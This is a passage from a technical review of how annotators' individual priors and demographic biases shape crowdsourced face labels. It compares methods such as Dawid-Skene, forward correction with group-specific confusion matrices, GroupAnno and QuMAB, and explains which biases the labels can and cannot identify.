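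In the dataset of 5,500 faces, 60 people rated every face and largely agreed. None had preferences that were, overall, opposite to the group's. The average rating correlated at 0.777 with individual ratings, which left little individual variation to explain. The free transform helped only when the encoder had 500 ratings from a person.

Image-specific offsets did not carry over to new faces. For attractiveness ratings of unseen faces, the model with offsets reached a correlation of 0.203, compared with 0.441 for reweighting.

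A researcher who wants to estimate priors from face similarity can therefore reasonably start with one positive weight per dimension. The free transform requires estimating 64 numbers per person instead of eight, so its poor performance with 20 triplets is not strong evidence that nobody has unusual associations. But even with an average of 243 triplets per person, it improved accuracy by only 0.3 points.

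### Conflicting results on background

Andrews and colleagues also tested whether an annotator's background can be predicted from their mask. For each characteristic, they took the two largest groups among annotators with at least 200 judgments and trained a linear classifier to predict an annotator's group from their mask alone. The classifier reached an AUC of 86% to 88% for nationality, region of ancestry and subregion of ancestry. The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a random member of one group a higher score than a random member of the other, so guessing would give 50%. The results for age and gender were also above chance.

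The three highest results probably come from mostly the same people, so they are closer to one finding than to three. The nationality comparison was between Americans and Indians. One ancestry comparison was between Europe and Asia, and the other was between Western Europe and Southern Asia.

Higashi came to nearly the opposite conclusion from the same dataset. Higashi used descriptions estimated from 60 triplets to predict an annotator's region of ancestry, with a balanced accuracy of 41.0%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. (Balanced accuracy is the proportion classified correctly in each group, averaged over the groups.) Balanced accuracy for gender was 51.3%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the descriptions did not predict age. In the arrangement experiment with varied faces, predictions of a participant's race were correct 34.8% of the time, compared with 33.5% for guessing. Higashi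 does not report a test for nationality.

The two analyses differ in several ways.

| | Analysis of the masks | Analysis of the encoder's descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers describing each person | One for each of 22 dimensions | Four |
| Judgments per person | At least 200 | 60 |
| Ancestry groups | The two largest | Three, judging by the chance level |
| Measure | AUC | Balanced accuracy |
| Result for ancestry | 86% to 88% | 41.0% |

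Neither paper explains the conflict, so the explanations below are inferences. The choice of measure accounts for little of it. If the classifier's scores follow a bell curve in each group, an AUC of 87% corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 79% for two groups. The presence of a third group accounts for more of the conflict, but a classifier that sorted two groups this well and never recognised the third would still have a balanced accuracy of 53%.

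The number of values per person may explain much of the rest. Suppose the two groups differ by 0.34 standard deviations on each of 22 independent weights. A classifier using all of them would have an AUC of about 87%, although group membership would account for less than 3% of the variation in any one weight. With four such values, it would classify about 63% of the people in the two groups correctly. If it again never recognised a third group, its balanced accuracy would be 42%, close to what Higashi found. The masks are not independent, since some dimensions are near copies, but the calculation shows that both results could be correct. Background would then have a small effect on many weights. The combined effect would be easy to detect, but background would be of little use for predicting what one person attends to. This fits Higashi's view that demographic characteristics explain little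 of the variation between people.

Differences in the quality or amount of work could also have helped the classifier. A mask depends partly on how many judgments a person made and how consistent those judgments were. If American and Indian annotators differed in either respect, the classifier could separate them even if they attended to the same attributes. Similarly, the descriptions in the arrangement experiment contained weak traces of participants' gender and of whether they were students or online workers, which almost disappeared once Higashi allowed for how consistent each person was. Andrews and colleagues could check this by scaling all the masks to the same size and using the same number of judgments from each annotator.

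Longer records may also matter, since 200 judgments give a more precise estimate than 60. The most useful next step would be to run both analyses on the same annotators, judgments and groups.

### The annotator and the person shown

Similarity judgments show which attributes people use, but many datasets collect labels that are closer to opinions. In *Investigating Labeler Bias in Face Annotation for Machine Learning*, Haliburton, Ghebremedhin and colleagues (2023) asked 98 people to estimate strangers' income from portraits and rate their warmth, competence, status and competitiveness. The annotators were split equally across seven ethnic groups and both sexes, and each rated 14 portraits, one for every combination of ethnicity and sex. The portraits came from the FairFace dataset, where crowd workers had guessed each person's ethnicity.

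In *Uncovering labeler bias in machine learning annotation tasks*, Haliburton, Leusmann and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with 98 annotators and 56 new portraits of people who had reported their own ethnicity and sex. The table gives effect sizes as partial eta squared, the share of variation an effect explains after excluding the variation explained by other effects. Asterisks mark statistically significant effects.

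| Rating | Annotator's ethnicity | Portrait's ethnicity | Portrait's sex | Combination of both ethnicities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.14* | 0.27* | 0.17* | 0.08 |
| Warmth | 0.07 | 0.03* | 0.15* | 0.07 |
| Competence | 0.24* | 0.07* | 0.09* | 0.07 |
| Status | 0.18* | 0.27* | 0.12* | 0.05 |
| Competition | 0.10 | 0.16* | 0.13* | 0.10* |

These numbers are not directly comparable across columns, because with seven groups of 14 annotators, chance alone would produce about 0.07 for the annotator's ethnicity and for the combination, but only about 0.01 for the portrait's ethnicity or sex. For income estimates, the effect of the annotator's ethnicity is therefore about twice its chance level, and the effect of the portrait's ethnicity is more than twenty times its chance level.

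The columns also describe different kinds of bias. An effect of the annotator's ethnicity means that some groups of annotators give higher ratings overall, perhaps only because they use the scale differently, which does not favour any of the people shown. An effect of the portrait's ethnicity means that annotators on average rate some groups of people higher than others. Only a combined effect of the two would show that different groups of annotators favour different people, and it was significant for one of the five ratings (p = 0.043). That could easily be chance, although 14 annotators per group is too few to rule out a modest effect. There was stronger evidence that the annotator's sex and the portrait's sex combined to affect ratings of competition (effect size 0.09).

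The effect of the portrait's ethnicity is uncertain because each ethnicity had only eight portraits. Clothing, photo quality or the particular people who volunteered could account for some of the effect. The researchers had collected the subjects' real incomes but compared the income estimates with annotators' other ratings instead, so their analysis does not measure how wrong the estimates were.

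In a second experiment, Haliburton and colleagues asked 210 people to draw boxes around cars, cyclists and pedestrians in ten street scenes, a task that leaves little room for stereotypes. The overlap between these boxes and the reference boxes still varied with the annotator's ethnicity, with an effect size of 0.08 against about 0.03 expected from chance. The annotator's sex made no detectable difference. The researchers did not identify the cause, and they warn against concluding that some ethnic groups are generally better annotators. Differences in equipment or experience could plausibly explain the result. Recruitment may also have contributed, since 63.8% of the people who answered the screening survey were White and only 2.4% were South East Asian, so the researchers could be far less selective about some groups than others.

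### Recruiting a diverse pool

Andrews and colleagues conclude that diverse annotators are necessary to reduce bias, and acknowledge that their pool was unbalanced. Haliburton and colleagues likewise recommend recording annotators' demographics, recruiting a diverse sample and publishing its composition. They also advise balancing ethnicities between the people who label the training data and those who label the test data, because otherwise a difference between annotators can look like a failure of the classifier.

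The evidence supports this advice mainly as protection against a skewed annotator pool, and the benefit for any single attribute may be modest. If two groups differ by 0.34 standard deviations in how much they rely on skin colour, changing the pool from 90% one group to an even split moves the average by about 0.14 standard deviations. Small shifts on many attributes can still add up, and groups may differ more on tasks that ask for opinions than on similarity judgments.

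Demographic balance is a poor way to ensure a variety of priors, however. If background explains only a few per cent of the variation in each weight, a pool from one country already contains most of the variety, and two people from different countries may well attend to the same things. Group labels can also be misleading. In Higashi's results on attractiveness, raters differed most in whether they preferred male or female faces, yet women attracted to men and men attracted to women had similar levels of this preference.

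A more direct approach would be to give every annotator about 20 screening judgments, estimate their weights with an encoder, and choose or reweight annotators so that no attribute dominates. Nobody appears to have tried this with face labels. The estimates from one session are only moderately stable, so researchers would need to repeat the screening in long projects. The screening also raises a privacy concern. Higashi did not release participants' estimated descriptions because others could misuse them in hiring or surveillance, and selecting paid annotators by their estimated priors is a hiring decision.

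Neither kind of balance removes a bias that most annotators share. Haliburton and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a diverse pool might not be enough. The later experiment supports this, because the portrait's ethnicity strongly affected income estimates even though the annotators came equally from seven ethnic groups. Adding more annotators with the same stereotype makes the average more precise but no fairer to the people in the portraits.

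## Correcting class labels when errors depend on the person shown

Most methods for combining answers to a fixed question, such as "is this person smiling?", assume that each face has one true answer. Unlike in free grouping, a label can therefore be wrong, and it matters to the people in the photographs whether some of them are mislabelled more often than others.

Suppose annotators miss 5% of smiles on light-skinned faces and 20% on dark-skinned faces. The usual remedy is to show each face to several people and take a majority vote. If five annotators err independently, each with probability p, the vote is wrong whenever at least three of them err:

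P(vote wrong) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

| Individual error rate | Error rate of the vote |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 5.8% |
| 60% | 68% |

Voting lowers the error rate for both groups and shrinks the gap between them from 15 percentage points to less than 6. But the ratio of the two error rates grows from 4 to 50, and with eleven annotators it would be about 2,000. If both groups have the same number of smiling faces, dark-skinned people account for 80% of the smiles that a single annotator misses and 98% of those still missed after voting.

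The bottom row shows that voting makes an error more common when most people make it. Assuming that people err independently also makes voting look more accurate, because if everyone misses the same faint smiles, the vote has a 20% miss rate too.

### Estimating the truths and the error rates together

A vote counts everyone equally. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates how reliable each annotator is without knowing any true answers. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, describe it as one of the most influential models in crowdsourcing. It gives each annotator a *confusion matrix*, a table of the probabilities that the annotator gives each label when each class is the true one. Someone with a strict idea of what counts as a smile might have this one:

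| | Person is smiling | Person is not smiling |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator answers "smiling" | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Annotator answers "not smiling" | 0.20 | 0.95 |

The matrix distinguishes this annotator, who mostly errs in one direction, from a careless one who errs equally in both.

1. Start with provisional truths. The share of annotators who answered "smiling" can serve as the probability that the person is smiling.
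2. Compare each annotator's labels with the provisional truths to estimate their confusion matrix. Estimate how common each class is as well.
3. Use the matrices to recalculate the probability of each possible truth for every face.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

For step 3, let d(k) be the frequency of class k, yₘ the label that annotator m gave, and Aₘ(yₘ, k) the probability of that label if k is the truth. Then

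P(truth is k, given the labels) ∝ d(k) × Πₘ Aₘ(yₘ, k).

The probabilities multiply because the method assumes that annotators err independently once the truth is fixed.

Suppose half of all faces are smiling, one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The first answers "smiling" and the others answer "not smiling". These answers have a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the person is smiling and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if not, so the probability that the person is smiling is 80%. A majority vote would label the face "not smiling". When the method returns to step 2, it counts this face as 0.8 of a smiling face and 0.2 of an unsmiling one.

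All the information comes from the pattern of agreement among annotators. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, three annotators who have labelled enough of the same images can make the matrices identifiable if each person's labels help distinguish all the classes. The researcher still cannot tell from the data which class is which, and so has to assume that annotators are usually right. As with crowdclustering, the result can also depend on the starting values.

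Ibrahim and colleagues compare majority voting with Dawid-Skene on three crowdsourced datasets. Dawid-Skene lowered the error rate from 34.9% to 30.0% on one, from 21.3% to 12.0% on another, and from 10.3% to about 7% on the third. This advantage can disappear when each item has few labels. Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023), in *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, tried both methods on judgments of whether one sentence follows from another. Dawid-Skene was more accurate than majority voting with five labels per item (89.9% against 84.5%) but slightly less accurate with two (75.7% against 76.9%).

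Ueda and colleagues also found that in two of four datasets, the people who answered most often tended to be less accurate. They gave less weight to answers from people who were likely to answer, which raised the vote's accuracy with two labels to 80.9%. In simulations, the same weighting made results worse when the most frequent answerers were the most accurate, and a researcher without true answers usually can't tell which case applies.

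### Training a classifier through the matrices

If the goal is a classifier, the researcher can skip the combined labels and train it on each person's answers. Let f(x) be the classifier's probabilities for the true class of image x. *Forward correction* multiplies them by an annotator's confusion matrix to predict what that annotator will answer:

pₘ(x) = Aₘ f(x).

Training then minimises −log of the probability that pₘ(x) gives to the annotator's actual label, summed over all the labels. Suppose the classifier is 90% sure that a person is smiling. The strict annotator above should answer "smiling" with probability 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 72.5%. If this annotator answers "not smiling", the loss is −log 0.275, or 1.29. Without the correction, it would be −log 0.1, or 2.30. The correction therefore reduces the loss when the classifier disagrees with someone who often misses smiles. After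 training, the researcher removes the matrices and uses f alone.

The classifier and the matrices can be trained together, and even faces with a single label are useful because labels on similar images provide information about them. But the predictions depend only on the product of Aₘ and f, so a change in one can compensate for a change in the other. Ibrahim and colleagues give conditions that rule this out. One condition is that every class has some images that certainly belong to it and an annotator who almost always recognises that class.

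Hagerer, Szabo and colleagues (2021) checked whether the learned matrices are accurate in *End-to-End Annotator Bias Approximation on Crowdsourced Single-Label Sentiment Analysis*. They used hotel reviews, each rated by the person who wrote it, and learned one matrix for men and one for women while keeping a trained classifier fixed. The matrices did not match the actual rates at which the ratings differed from the classifier's predictions. Removing the logarithm from the loss made the matrices match these rates almost exactly and reduced the standard deviation of their entries over 50 training runs from 7.7% to 2.8%. Although the comparison was with the classifier's predictions rather than known true labels, it suggests that forward correction can produce matrices that misdescribe the annotators, so the matrices need a separate check before anyone treats them as measurements.

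### Why one matrix per annotator is not enough

An ordinary confusion matrix assumes that an annotator makes the same errors whoever is in the photograph. *Fair-OBNC* (2024) defines group-dependent noise as noise in which the chance of a wrong label depends on both the true class and the person's sensitive group.

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of light-skinned and dark-skinned people, and 60% of each group are smiling. An annotator misses 5% of smiles on light-skinned faces and 20% on dark-skinned faces, and wrongly labels 5% of unsmiling faces in both groups as smiling. A single confusion matrix for this annotator averages the two miss rates to 12.5%.

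| Share of people smiling | Light-skinned | Dark-skinned |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 60% | 60% |
| According to the annotator's labels | 59% | 50% |
| After correction with one matrix | 65.5% | 54.5% |
| After correction with one matrix per group | 60% | 60% |

The single matrix widens the false gap from 9 points to 11, because it corrects too much for light-skinned people and too little for dark-skinned people. Forward correction has the same flaw, because a classifier that can detect skin colour fits the labels best by predicting that dark-skinned people are less likely to smile.

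The remedy is a separate matrix for each value of the sensitive attribute. If s is the group of the person shown, the prediction becomes

pₘ(x, s) = Aₘ,ₛ f(x),

where Aₘ,ₛ contains annotator m's error rates for that group. The group is only necessary during training, since the researcher removes the matrices afterwards.

Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, developed a version that pools all the annotators. Each group has two error rates, ε⁺ for missing a positive case and ε⁻ for wrongly reporting one. They correct the loss instead of the predictions. For a positive label, the usual loss ℓ(+) becomes

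((1 − ε⁻) ℓ(+) − ε⁺ ℓ(−)) / (1 − ε⁺ − ε⁻),

and for a negative label the signs are exchanged. On average, this equals the loss that the true labels would have given.

To test the method, Wang and colleagues deliberately flipped labels in existing tables of data, with different error rates for different groups. On Adult, a dataset with men and women as the groups, a classifier trained on the original labels was right 83.8% of the time, and one trained on the flipped labels 76.1%. Correcting the loss raised accuracy to 81.2% when the method received the true error rates. When it had to estimate them, accuracy was 76.0%, no better than without the correction, although the classifier's errors became more even between men and women. Applying the estimated version to the original labels lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 77.0%, so correcting labels that may not need it can substantially reduce accuracy.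 The experiments involved neither faces nor individual annotators, so they support using a matrix for each annotator and group only indirectly.

### What the extra matrices cost

With K possible labels, one confusion matrix contains K(K − 1) independent numbers, and each additional group requires as many again.

| Numbers to estimate per annotator | One matrix | Two skin-colour groups | Ten skin tones |
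|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling or not | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| Seven expressions | 42 | 84 | 420 |

Estimating even four numbers for an annotator takes a fair number of faces with known answers. With 50 smiling faces from each group, the difference between missing 5% in one group and 20% in the other has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so 50 per group is roughly the minimum for detecting that difference in one annotator. If half of the faces are smiling, the test needs 200 in total. Matched probes would need fewer, because they compare the same annotator's answers to nearly identical faces.

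The researcher also has to know each person's skin colour, which annotators label unreliably. If a fifth of the faces in each group belong in the other, true miss rates of 5% and 20% will appear to be 8% and 17%.

Fitting Dawid-Skene to each group separately may work without known answers, depending on how the errors arise. Suppose five annotators each miss 60% of smiles on dark-skinned faces, independently of one another, but see a smile on only 5% of unsmiling ones. If two of the five answer "smiling", the labels have a probability of 0.4² × 0.6³ = 0.035 for a smiling person and 0.05² × 0.95³ = 0.002 for an unsmiling one. If half of the people are smiling, this person is 94% likely to be smiling, although the majority label is "not smiling". With enough data, the method could correct an error that majority voting makes more common.

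If instead everyone misses the same 60% of smiles, those faces get five answers of "not smiling", just as most unsmiling faces do. Only faces whose correct labels are known could reveal this shared bias. Wang and colleagues' method for estimating error rates has the same weakness. They train a preliminary classifier on the noisy labels and look for labels that it confidently contradicts, but a classifier trained on consistently missed smiles is likely to miss them too.

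Some newer models let the confusion matrix depend on the whole image, so nobody has to specify groups. Ibrahim and colleagues report that one of these, COINNet, reached 92.1% on a set of object photographs, compared with 87.4% for ordinary forward correction. But such a flexible matrix is hard to separate from the classifier. COINNet separates the two by assuming that each annotator has one constant matrix with occasional exceptions. That assumption would fail for an annotator who applied a stricter standard to every dark-skinned face, because the exceptions would be too regular.

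### Pooling annotators who have few labels

Many crowd workers label too few images for even one matrix. GroupAnno, by Liu, Thekinen and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing*, deals with this by borrowing information from annotators of similar background. These groups describe the annotators, not the people they label. For annotator r, the expected rate of recognising a positive case is

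μᵣ = u + π(gender) + π(age) + π(education) + π(language) + πᵣ,

where u is the average for everyone, the next four terms are group effects and πᵣ is the individual's own deviation. A similar sum applies to negative cases. The annotator's actual rate follows a beta distribution around μᵣ, and an extended version of the Dawid-Skene procedure estimates everything together with a text classifier.

In a simplified example, a group misses 20% of smiles on average, and the model gives this average the weight of 40 labels. A new member who has missed none of 10 smiles gets an estimated miss rate of 8/50, or 16%. After 200 smiles without a miss, the estimate is 8/240, or about 3%. Pooling prevents hasty conclusions from ten labels, but it also means the model initially assumes that a careful new member makes as many errors as the group does on average.

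Liu and colleagues tested GroupAnno on Wikipedia comments. About ten people had judged each comment for aggression, personal attacks or toxicity. The table compares GroupAnno with the best existing method, which models each annotator individually.

| Accuracy of the classifier | Individual annotators only | GroupAnno |
|---|---|---|
| Aggression | 95.9% | 96.3% |
| Personal attacks | 95.1% | 96.0% |
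| Toxicity | 95.8% | 96.2% |

The improvements were less than one percentage point, though Liu and colleagues describe them as significant. The gains were slightly larger in simulated data, where the researchers had built in the group differences.

The central assumption is that people from the same background make similar errors. Liu and colleagues tested this by checking whether each background characteristic was related to annotators' rates of recognising positive and negative cases on the three tasks. Age had a significant effect in all six tests, education in none, and gender and language in most, so the assumption holds only for some characteristics. But even when group averages differ significantly, the differences within groups may be much larger, and pooling only helps much if the groups are fairly uniform.

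The test also treated the majority vote as the truth, so if most of a comment's annotators were young, an older annotator with a different standard would appear to be making errors. A better test would check whether a new annotator's background predicts their first few labels better than an average over all annotators does. Background may not help with faces, since it explained little of what individuals attended to in Higashi's data. Researchers can also avoid demographic groups altogether by using Community BCC, a model Ueda and colleagues mention, which infers groups of similar annotators from the labels themselves.

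### Allowing for difficult images

Some smiles are hard for everyone to see. *Item response models*, which psychologists developed for analysing tests, treat annotators as test takers and images as questions. In the version with two numbers per image, annotator j labels image i correctly with probability

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αᵢ(θⱼ − βᵢ))),

where θⱼ is the annotator's ability, βᵢ is the image's difficulty and αᵢ is how sharply the image separates able annotators from less able ones. With αᵢ = 1, an annotator of ability 1 has an 88% chance of being right about a face of difficulty −1 and a 50% chance with a face of difficulty 1. The model can make dark-skinned faces harder for all annotators, for instance because of poor lighting. It has no way to represent one annotator whose ability drops only for those faces.

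*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on six datasets of images, text and audio without giving them the true answers. The models recovered the true answers best on four of the six, though by small margins. The researchers also trained classifiers directly on annotators' labels with several methods, including forward correction. They measured calibration and F1, which combines the share of a classifier's positive answers that are right with the share of positive cases it finds. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the faces it rates 80% likely to be smiling are smiling. No method was significantly better than training on the majority vote on both measures, and the method with the best F1 was poorly calibrated.

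This result is disappointing for such complex methods, but not conclusive. The researchers did not tune the methods' settings, which can change results substantially, and on one dataset the vote was already right 99.2% of the time. They also did not check whether errors affected some groups of people more than others. A method could reduce that disparity without raising the overall score.

### Whether to look for a single truth

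Wullschleger and colleagues warn that their ability estimates could be biased against annotators who hold valid minority views. Such a model, like a quality check against the majority, may rate an annotator as unreliable for seeing smiles that most others miss.

Zhang, Lian and colleagues (2025) go further in *QuMAB* and argue against aiming for a single true label. They point out that subjective questions often have none, and that each crowd worker usually labels too few items for a consensus to be reliable. Their model instead predicts what each annotator would answer. It learns a list of numbers for each person, called a query, that determines which parts of the image the model uses for that person. The queries also influence one another, so the model can draw on similar annotators to improve its predictions for people who have given few labels.

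The researchers tested QuMAB on 4,300 city photographs, which ten people had rated for impressions such as happiness and safety, and on about 5,200 video clips, which 13 people had labelled for emotion. For the photographs, it predicted 58% to 64% of individual ratings correctly, depending on the impression, compared with 52% to 59% for the best of three earlier methods. For the clips, its average accuracy was 84%, compared with 80% for the best earlier method. The clip average is hard to interpret because accuracy was at least 92% for the ten people who had labelled about 1,000 clips each but only 40% to 61% for the three who had labelled over 5,000 each, even though more labels should make a person easier to predict.

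QuMAB can also fill in missing labels before a vote. When Zhang and colleagues hid 40% of the labels for the clips, a majority vote on the remaining labels matched the full vote 81% of the time. Replacing the hidden labels with QuMAB's predictions raised this to 88%. They acknowledge that the full vote may itself be biased, so the test shows that the model can predict the consensus, but not that the consensus is right.

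Because a model like this takes the image as input, it could learn that an annotator requires a broader smile from dark-skinned people, even if nobody has labelled skin colour. But it would reproduce this habit rather than correct it. To call the habit an error, a researcher needs a standard that does not come from the annotators.

That is the best argument for seeking a single truth, and it is convincing when someone can check the answer independently, for example because the photographer asked the person to smile. It is much weaker for questions such as whether someone looks friendly, where the spread of answers may be all there is to know. Annotators can still be unfair when answering such questions. Two people may reasonably disagree about how broad a smile must be for a face to look friendly, but neither has a good reason to require a broader one from dark-skinned people. Matched probes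 can detect this double standard even when no true answer exists.

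## Testing whether prior and data have been separated

A model can predict annotators' labels well and still attribute them to the wrong cause. If someone keeps sorting faces by skin colour, the cause may be habit or the images shown, and a model may fit the labels equally well whichever it assumes. Before testing a fitted model, it is worth checking whether the labels could ever distinguish the two explanations.

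One can show that a quantity isn't identifiable by finding a change to the model's parameters that alters the quantity but leaves every prediction the same. More labels can't make it identifiable, because both versions of the model will fit them equally well.

### Weight that can move between people and grids

In Context Embedding Networks, only the sum of an annotator's weight uₐₜ and a grid's weight v_gₜ on dimension t affects the distances between images. Now add a constant c to every annotator's weight on one dimension and subtract it from every grid's. The sum stays the same,

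(uₐₜ + c) + (v_gₜ − c) = uₐₜ + v_gₜ,

and so do all the distances. In this example, c is 0.3.

| Weight on skin colour | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Annotator 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Grid 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Grid 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Annotator 2 has almost no prior for skin colour in the first version and a moderate one in the second, where grid 1 no longer draws any attention to skin colour. Both versions predict the same labels and have the same gap of 0.5 between the two annotators. A researcher can therefore tell how much more one annotator relies on skin colour than another, but not how much of the crowd's attention to it comes from the annotators and how much from the images.

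This follows from the equations of Kim and colleagues, though they don't report it, and it holds only while every weight is at least zero. Under that condition, the sparsity penalty doesn't help to choose between the versions, because it increases by c for the annotator and decreases by c for the grid. The condition also limits c to the range from −0.1 to 0.3 in the first version, since any value outside it would make some weight negative.

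If one annotator and one grid both have a weight of zero, c can only be zero. This may well happen in a model that training has pushed towards few dimensions, but it usually doesn't mean that the labels have settled the split. The labels only require each distance to be on the right side of a margin, and a small positive weight usually satisfies them as well as zero does. The zero then comes from the penalty, so the split reflects the researcher's preference for simple models.

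The ambiguity is worse if only one person sorts each grid, as seems to have happened with the celebrity faces. Raising one annotator's weight and lowering the weights of that person's grids then affects nobody else, so the constant can differ from person to person. If the context encoder can give each grid any weights, even the differences between annotators become meaningless. Sharing grids prevents this, because a grid's weight can fall by only one amount, so everyone who sorts it must have the same constant. Chains of shared grids extend this constraint to the whole crowd.

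The simplest item response model has a similar ambiguity. In the version Wullschleger and colleagues describe, the probability of a correct label depends on the annotator's ability minus the image's difficulty, so adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves every probability unchanged. They assume in advance that typical values are near zero, which is a sensible way to choose among these equivalent solutions, but it means that a high average ability is not evidence of a good crowd.

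### Rotated maps and swapped names

Crowdclustering's map can rotate freely, as noted earlier, because its predictions depend on the images only through xₐ′Wx_b. Let Q be a rotation, which means that Q′Q is the identity matrix. Rotating every position to Qx and changing every annotator's matrix to QWQ′ gives

(Qxₐ)′(QWQ′)(Qx_b) = xₐ′(Q′Q)W(Q′Q)x_b = xₐ′Wx_b,

so all the probabilities stay the same.

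A rotation can change the matrices substantially. In the earlier example, an annotator who sorted by gender had a diagonal matrix with entries of 0.5 for gender and 0.02 for skin colour. After a rotation of 45 degrees, both diagonal entries are 0.26 and both off-diagonal entries are 0.24. An annotator with the reverse preference has the same diagonal entries after the rotation, but off-diagonal entries of -0.24. Anyone who read the diagonal as a list of weights would wrongly conclude that the two annotators had identical priors.

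Models of class labels can swap the names of the classes. In the Dawid-Skene model, the probability of the labels y that several annotators give to one image is

P(y) = Σₖ d(k) Πₘ Aₘ(yₘ, k).

Swapping the true classes "smiling" and "not smiling" in the class frequencies d and in every confusion matrix leaves the likelihood unchanged, because it only reorders the terms of the sum. The strict annotator from the previous section, who recognised 80% of smiles, would then answer "smiling" for 80% of unsmiling people and 5% of smiling ones. Wullschleger and colleagues note the same symmetry in their one- and two-parameter models and deal with it by starting from the majority vote.

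A single annotator can also swap names. *Permutation-Invariant Consensus over Crowdsourced Labels* (Giancola, Paffenroth and Whitehill, 2018) describes a hypothetical annotator who labels surprised faces as fearful and fearful faces as surprised. A majority vote counts these labels as errors, although they still indicate which faces have the same expression. The paper's method gives each annotator a matrix that can represent such a swap. In an example with three annotators and ten points, one annotator used different names for the groups. The majority vote was right for eight points, while the method recovered all ten.

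The model can detect this swap because the other annotators provide a reference. If everyone had swapped the names, the data would look the same as if nobody had. Giancola and colleagues therefore offer an optional penalty that pulls each matrix towards the default names, for tasks where most people probably use them. Pairwise labels avoid the problem because they record only which images go together.

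### A bias that everyone shares

The same kind of algebra explains why a bias shared by all annotators cannot be detected. In each model, anything the annotators have in common can be represented as a property of the images instead.

- In a model with personal weights, a shared preference for skin colour can simply make that axis of the map longer, as described earlier.
- In Context Embedding Networks, a constant that every annotator's weight contains can move to the grids, where it looks like an effect of context.
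- In forward correction, suppose that everyone's labels contain the same distortion B as well as individual errors Aₘ. Since (AₘB)f = Aₘ(Bf), a classifier that learns the distorted classes Bf fits as well as one that learns the true classes f.

Suppose all the annotators see dark-skinned faces as more masculine. The map will then place the dark-skinned woman closer to the men than the light-skinned woman is. The map partly describes how the annotators see the faces, but because they all agree with it, it appears to describe only the faces themselves.

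Comparing the annotators with each other can't reveal the bias, because the shared part, c, cancels out: (uₐ + c) − (u_b + c) = uₐ − u_b. Hiring people who don't share the bias might reveal it. Higashi compares two crowds, though the subject is taste in art. Among 553 people who had rated artworks, individual tastes differed widely, and adding personal weights raised the correlation between predicted and actual ratings by 0.123. For 129 people, mainly university students in Japan and China, who had rated a subset of the same works, the gain was only 0.028. Reducing the first dataset to a similar size still left a gain of at least 0.093, so sample size doesn't explain the difference. A researcher with only the first crowd might have concluded that these artworks naturally divide people, but the division depended heavily on who was rating them. A second crowd still wouldn't reveal a stereotype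 that both crowds hold.

### Predicting new grids and new people

The algebra shows what no test can recover from the labels alone. For everything else, a researcher can run a sequence of tests.

| Test | What failure looks like |
|---|---|
| Predict sortings of new grids, then judgments by new people | The advantage of modelling annotators disappears |
| Compare with the average of everyone except the person tested | The average predicts the person just as well |
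| Swap the annotators' weights | Accuracy hardly changes |
| Fit the model several times | The predictions agree but the weights don't |
| Simulate annotators with known priors | The model recovers the wrong priors |
| Compare with outside labels | The weights don't match them |

The test grids have to be entirely new. Kim and colleagues held out 15% of their data as whole grids. Withholding individual pairs would have made the test much too easy, because a model that has seen someone group A with B and B with C can infer that the same person grouped A with C. Using whole new grids also helps with the ambiguity between an annotator and that annotator's own grids, because weights the context encoder has memorised for old grids are of no use on new ones. Testing on new grids can't detect a constant shifted from all the annotators to all the grids, because the sum stays the same.

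Testing on new people requires a model that can describe someone from a small sample, such as the encoder in Higashi's study. In that study, the model with image-specific offsets clearly failed on the set of 4,921 faces, where it was about 5 percentage points less accurate on new people's triplets than a model with no individual differences.

The average used for comparison also has to exclude the person being tested. Higashi found that including their judgments raised the average's correlation with them by about 0.03. This increase would have hidden most of the 0.043 benefit of modelling individuals for the arrangements of varied faces. The opposite mistake is to compare a model with a baseline that is too weak. For ratings of landscape photographs, personal weights raised the correlation from 0.444 to 0.453, but the photographs' average ratings reached 0.483.

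If a model doesn't beat the average, the researcher still has to check whether it used the information about individuals. Higashi's first encoder was variational, meaning it described each person by a probability distribution instead of fixed numbers. Training penalised every departure from one standard distribution, and the encoder minimised the penalty by giving everyone the same description. The rest of the model learned to predict without the encoder's output. A researcher could have mistaken the predictions for evidence that people judge faces alike, but the failure is easy to spot in the descriptions, which no longer varied between people. Higashi replaced the encoder with one that outputs fixed numbers and has only a mild penalty on their size.

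Swapping the annotators is a more direct check that the weights belong to particular people, and the face similarity model passed it. But people also differ in how finely they group and how careless they are, so accuracy can fall after a swap even if the weights contain nothing about attributes. A stricter test would swap weights only between people who make similar numbers of groups and are about equally consistent. With Context Embedding Networks, one can also keep the annotators and swap the grids to see how much the context contributes.

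### Repeated fits and simulated annotators

Two fits of the same model from different starting values may predict the same labels with different weights. Before comparing the fits, the researcher has to remove the differences that don't matter. For Context Embedding Networks, this means matching the order and scale of the axes and subtracting the average annotator's weight on each. If the remaining differences between annotators vary from fit to fit, the researcher shouldn't interpret them.

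Agreement between fits is weaker evidence, because the same penalty and similar starting values can lead to the same arbitrary choice every time. Deliberately changing an arbitrary choice is more informative. When Higashi rotated the axes of a map of photographs, the share of raters whose tastes seemed to conflict with the crowd's fell from 25% to between 12% and 21%. The corresponding share for artworks stayed above 50%. Artworks therefore still divided people more than photographs did, but the exact figure for photographs depended on the axes.

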